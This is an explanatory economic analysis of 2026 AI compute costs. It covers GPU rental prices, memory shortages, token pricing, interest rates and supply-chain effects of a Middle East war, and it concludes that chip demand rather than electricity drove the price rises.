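Tunguz noticed that B200 prices jumped around the time of major model releases. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, can take in very long texts, which requires more memory than older chips have. Labs release models so often that some of the timing could be coincidence, but model releases would explain the size of the increase better than electricity does.

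### The reasons sellers gave

Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, is a useful test because power did become more expensive in Europe. In May it announced that its on-demand prices would rise by an average of 29 percent. In an email to customers, Nebius attributed the increase to continued strong demand for advanced chips, according to 赵's *GPU云服务掀涨价潮*. It raised prices again from 1 October, with a B200, for example, going from $7.15 to $8.50 an hour.

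Expensive gas added 8 to 10 cents per kWh to German wholesale power prices this autumn, which adds 12 to 15 cents to the cost of running a Blackwell chip for an hour. That is about a tenth of Nebius's $1.35 increase, even if all its chips were in Germany and it had fixed none of its power prices. KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* reports that Nebius raised its memory prices by about 41 percent and its GPU prices by 17 to 21 percent. A memory shortage easily explains why memory prices rose more, but a higher electricity bill does not.

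Nebius had also tried auctioning Blackwell capacity. According to an investor whose analysis 赵 cites, customers paid 15 to 20 percent more than Nebius's previous highest price. The company could therefore charge more even if its costs had not changed.

CoreWeave's price increases fit the same explanation. The company had raised prices by more than 20 percent in late 2025, months before the war, The Decoder reports, and it raised them again in July, when its capacity was almost sold out.

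J.J. Kardwell, chief executive of the cloud company Vultr, came closest to blaming energy. In the spring, Kardwell said the main bottlenecks were long waits for hardware, slow data center construction, and limited power, since customers had already claimed what was available through 2026. Kardwell was describing a shortage of power capacity, though, rather than a high price for electricity.

A cloud company that attributes a price increase to demand for chips is probably being honest. Companies do not always give their real reasons for raising prices, but the war would have been a convenient excuse, and Amazon used fuel costs to justify its delivery surcharge.

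### Rents fell while European gas was expensive

By 23 November, the B200's rent had fallen 9 percent from its peak, the H200's 16 percent and the B300's 24 percent. SpaceX had cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips by up to 35 percent, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). Small customers had been paying $15 or more an hour because chips were scarce. The new price of $10 to $12 was close to what Anthropic and Google paid for large quantities.

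Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX offered them to new customers from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market price.

On 23 November, European gas still cost nearly three times its pre-war price. So chip rents had risen while American gas was cheap and started to fall while European gas was near its peak. Chip rents followed chip supply and demand much more closely than they followed either gas market.

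According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said the company's average GPU rental price was still rising despite the wider decline. He attributed the rise to large, tightly connected clusters, which were becoming more expensive even as groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer got cheaper.

Rental prices also differ between indexes. In mid-October, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in one index of transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Comparing an earlier transaction price with a later advertised price could therefore show an increase even if prices had not risen.

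Advertised prices for chips of different ages also suggest that customers were paying for newer technology rather than for expensive electricity. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, Sarı (2026) found that the median for the newest group rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. If expensive electricity had driven rents, those for older chips should have risen by a larger percentage, because electricity makes up a larger share of them. The comparison is limited, though, because it starts long before the war.

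### Why computing power was scarce

AI agents were the most visible new source of demand, since they use far more tokens than people chatting and often run in large numbers at once. Image and video generation also grew quickly. SemiAnalysis reported that by March it was almost impossible to rent recent Nvidia chips for any length of time, and that customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

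Memory was a major constraint on supply. In the first quarter, contract prices for two common types were on track to reach four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, so some data center operators delayed or abandoned purchases, which left fewer chips to rent. By summer, the price of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, had risen tenfold in a year, according to Blockworks' *Friday Charts*.

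Memory prices were already soaring in January, before the war, so the war did not start the memory shortage, even though South Korea makes much of the world's memory and imports its gas. Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* reports that Simon Wan and Tom Becker, portfolio managers at BlackRock, attributed rising chip prices to demand rather than supply problems.

Kedrosky thought companies might move computing work to the United States to escape expensive power, which could have added to the scarcity. The amount that moved was probably small compared with the growth in demand from agents, because existing data centers in Europe and Asia had little reason to shut down.

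### Token prices rose at the top and fell elsewhere

OpenAI's best models became much more expensive over the year, but the company also introduced very cheap ones. In the table, input tokens are those a model reads and output tokens are those it writes.

| OpenAI model | On sale from | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Before GPT-5.5 | $2.50 | $15 |
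| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $5 | $30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September 2026 | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The prices for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 come from the software company Apidog, and the others from OpenAI's own list.

OpenAI justified the higher prices by saying that the new models needed fewer tokens. For GPT-5.5, using fewer tokens offset only part of the increase. The model's price per token was double its predecessor's, and customers' costs rose by 49 to 92 percent, according to measurements reported by TokenFeed. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that "pricing tokens doesn’t make any sense" and that customers should look at the cost of a completed task, CloudZero reports.

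Forkast's less flattering explanation was that Anthropic charged the same $10 and $50 for its best model, and that both labs wanted to show healthy profit margins before going public. Neither explanation involves energy. Electricity is at most about 4 percent of what customers pay, so a doubling of its price would justify an increase of at most about 4 percent, far less than OpenAI's.

China is a useful comparison because the war barely affected its electricity prices. The Chinese lab Zhipu still raised its token prices by 83 percent in early 2026, Fast Company Middle East reported. But its competitor DeepSeek made a 75 percent price cut permanent, according to The AI Daily Brief.

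Anthropic kept the list price of its Opus models at $5 and $25, but the bill for the same work could still rise. Opus 4.7 split the same text into 32 to 45 percent more tokens than its predecessor did, according to TheRouter's *AI Cost Increases 2026*.

In July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, then its cheapest model, by about 80 percent. OpenAI said it had made the systems that run its models more efficient, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The article also noted growing pressure from cheap Chinese models. GPT-6 Sol and Luna later launched at about half the price of the models they replaced.

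The average price that customers paid fell from about 90 cents per million tokens at the start of the year to about 50 cents, according to a16z's *Charts of the Week*. Fortune (2026) reported that part of this decrease came from customers switching to simpler models. The decrease therefore overstates how much cheaper any one model became.

### How tokens got cheaper while chips got more expensive

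Tokens could get cheaper because each chip produced many more of them per hour. SemiAnalysis found that, with better hardware and software, Blackwell chips could generate up to 30 times as many tokens per second as the previous generation had a year earlier. At that rate, a B200 rented for $9.07 an hour would produce tokens for 82 percent less than an H100 rented for $1.70 an hour the year before. Most workloads gain less, but even a tenfold improvement would nearly halve the cost.

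Token prices had been falling for years, and they might have fallen faster without the war, so their decline does not rule out an effect. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that the price of the cheapest models halves every 1.1 years and that of mid-priced models every 1.55 years. An 8 percent cost increase, like the one an unhedged German data center faced this autumn, would delay that decline by six to nine weeks. In the United States, the delay would be too short to notice.

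### Usage limits and subscriptions

Agents are expensive for companies that charge a fixed monthly fee, because a subscriber who switches from chatting to running agents uses much more computing power for the same payment. A multi-step agent session uses 5 to 30 times as many tokens as a simple chat, according to *AI Token Pricing* (2026). GitHub, which Microsoft owns, started charging by the token for its coding assistant, Copilot, on 1 June, and gave the cost of serving agents under fixed fees as its reason.

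Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic adjusted their usage limits as agents' tasks grew longer. One AI company quoted by Fast Company Middle East explained its limits by calling capacity "a resource we manage thoughtfully". OpenAI included GPT-6 Astra in its existing $100 and $200 ChatGPT plans at no extra charge but capped the number of messages, according to Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026).

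Growing use could affect a business's AI spending more than the price per token. In July, customers of the software company Vercel paid 13.6 percent less per token on average but spent 37 percent more in total, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Bratton's *Why Anthropic Costs Are Unpredictable* reports that ServiceNow, another software company, used up its full-year budget for Anthropic's tools early. Such a company could reasonably say that AI had become more expensive, although much of the increase in spending came from using more of it.

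### Interest rates

The war may have raised the cost of new American data centers more through inflation and interest rates than through electricity. Before the war, investors expected the US Federal Reserve to cut rates further in 2026, according to The Information. Instead, the yield on 10-year government bonds rose by 0.47 percentage points in the first month of fighting.

The servers and networking in Epoch AI's 1-gigawatt data center cost roughly $25 billion, judging by their share of its yearly cost. If the owner borrowed all of that at a rate 0.47 percentage points higher, it would pay about $120 million more interest in the first year, or 1.4 percent of the data center's yearly cost. A 20 percent rise in electricity prices would add the same amount. An owner who had already borrowed at a fixed rate would pay no extra interest.

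The spending cuts that Otto feared in the spring did not happen. Meta raised its spending forecast, and Blockworks cites an estimate that chip sales will more than double in 2026, to $1.5 trillion.

Private credit funds, which lend to many data center builders, were under strain in the spring. The American Bazaar counted this among the war's effects, but The Information said it had little to do with the war. Investors were worried about the cost of the AI boom and about the funds' loans to software companies that AI might put out of business. By September, Morgan Stanley was warning that up to $300 billion of neocloud bonds could be vulnerable if token prices fell too far, Fortune reported.

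### Gas turbines

The turbine maker Siemens Energy said in June that the war had further increased demand for gas turbines, according to Oil & Gas 360's *Iran war adds to AI boom as demand for gas turbines rises* (2026). AI companies that want their own power plants may therefore have to pay more or wait longer.

A higher price for gas generators would add little to the cost of inference. The generators that Anthropic ordered cost $2 billion per gigawatt. If the war raised that by 10 percent, which is a guess, the extra $200 million per gigawatt, spread over the life of the plant, would add about 0.3 percent to a data center's yearly cost.

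A delay could be much more expensive. If a finished 1-gigawatt data center waited a month for its turbines, the owner would pay about $660 million for chips and buildings it could not use. But AI companies' demand had already pushed up turbine prices before the war, so it is hard to say how much of any delay the war caused.

### Helium and power for chip factories

Chip factories use helium to cool silicon wafers and prevent unwanted chemical reactions. Iranian attacks on Ras Laffan cut off about 30 percent of the world's supply, and helium's spot price rose sharply, according to Axios. The helium shortage did not necessarily make chips scarce.

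Epoch AI cites an estimate that chipmakers use about 24 percent of the world's helium. Even with a third of the supply gone, the rest would be almost three times what they need. They can also outbid most other buyers, because chips are very valuable and helium is a small part of their cost. Stored gas, recycling and long-term contracts gave them more time, and South Korea said in the spring that its reserves would last through June.

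More expensive power was an even smaller problem. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 8 percent of Taiwan's total. At the average industrial price, that cost about $3 billion, less than 3 percent of its revenue.

In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia sells a chip for $40,000 and pays its suppliers $10,000. If electricity accounts for 3 percent of what the suppliers receive, it costs $300 per chip. Doubling the price of electricity would add $300, less than 1 percent of the chip's price.

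A physical shortage of power would be more serious. In April, Ang cited an Oxford Economics forecast that Taiwan's industrial output could fall 0.7 percent below its expected level if energy shortages lasted six months. But South Korea's chip exports reached a record $32.8 billion in March, more than 150 percent higher than a year earlier, and global chip sales kept growing. This growth makes a severe disruption unlikely, but it does not rule out some lost production, because part of it came from higher prices.

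### Data centers and money in the Gulf

The damage to Amazon's data centers in March interrupted service, but those sites were not AI data centers. The greater danger was to Stargate UAE, a campus under construction for OpenAI that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had threatened to destroy. Its first stage of more than 1 gigawatt would equal over half of the computing capacity OpenAI reported for 2025. Losing the campus would make computing power scarcer only from its planned opening date, so it could not explain the higher rents of 2026.

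Gulf governments are also major investors in AI, and the war threatened the oil and gas income behind those investments. Their sovereign wealth funds hold more than $5 trillion. Epoch AI estimated that they put tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, while the whole industry's capital spending might soon exceed $1 trillion a year. If the Gulf investment stopped completely, it would hurt some companies badly but would reduce the industry's spending by only a few percent.

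In March, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they did not plan to change their investment strategies. Their oil income may have recovered, because by mid-October the Middle East was exporting more oil than before the war, at much higher prices. Qatar was worse off, since it could ship very little LNG.

Anthropic, which had been seeking money from the Gulf, raised about $81 billion in its November share sale. OpenAI has had more trouble raising money this autumn, but its slowing revenue growth and rising losses are enough to explain investors' caution.
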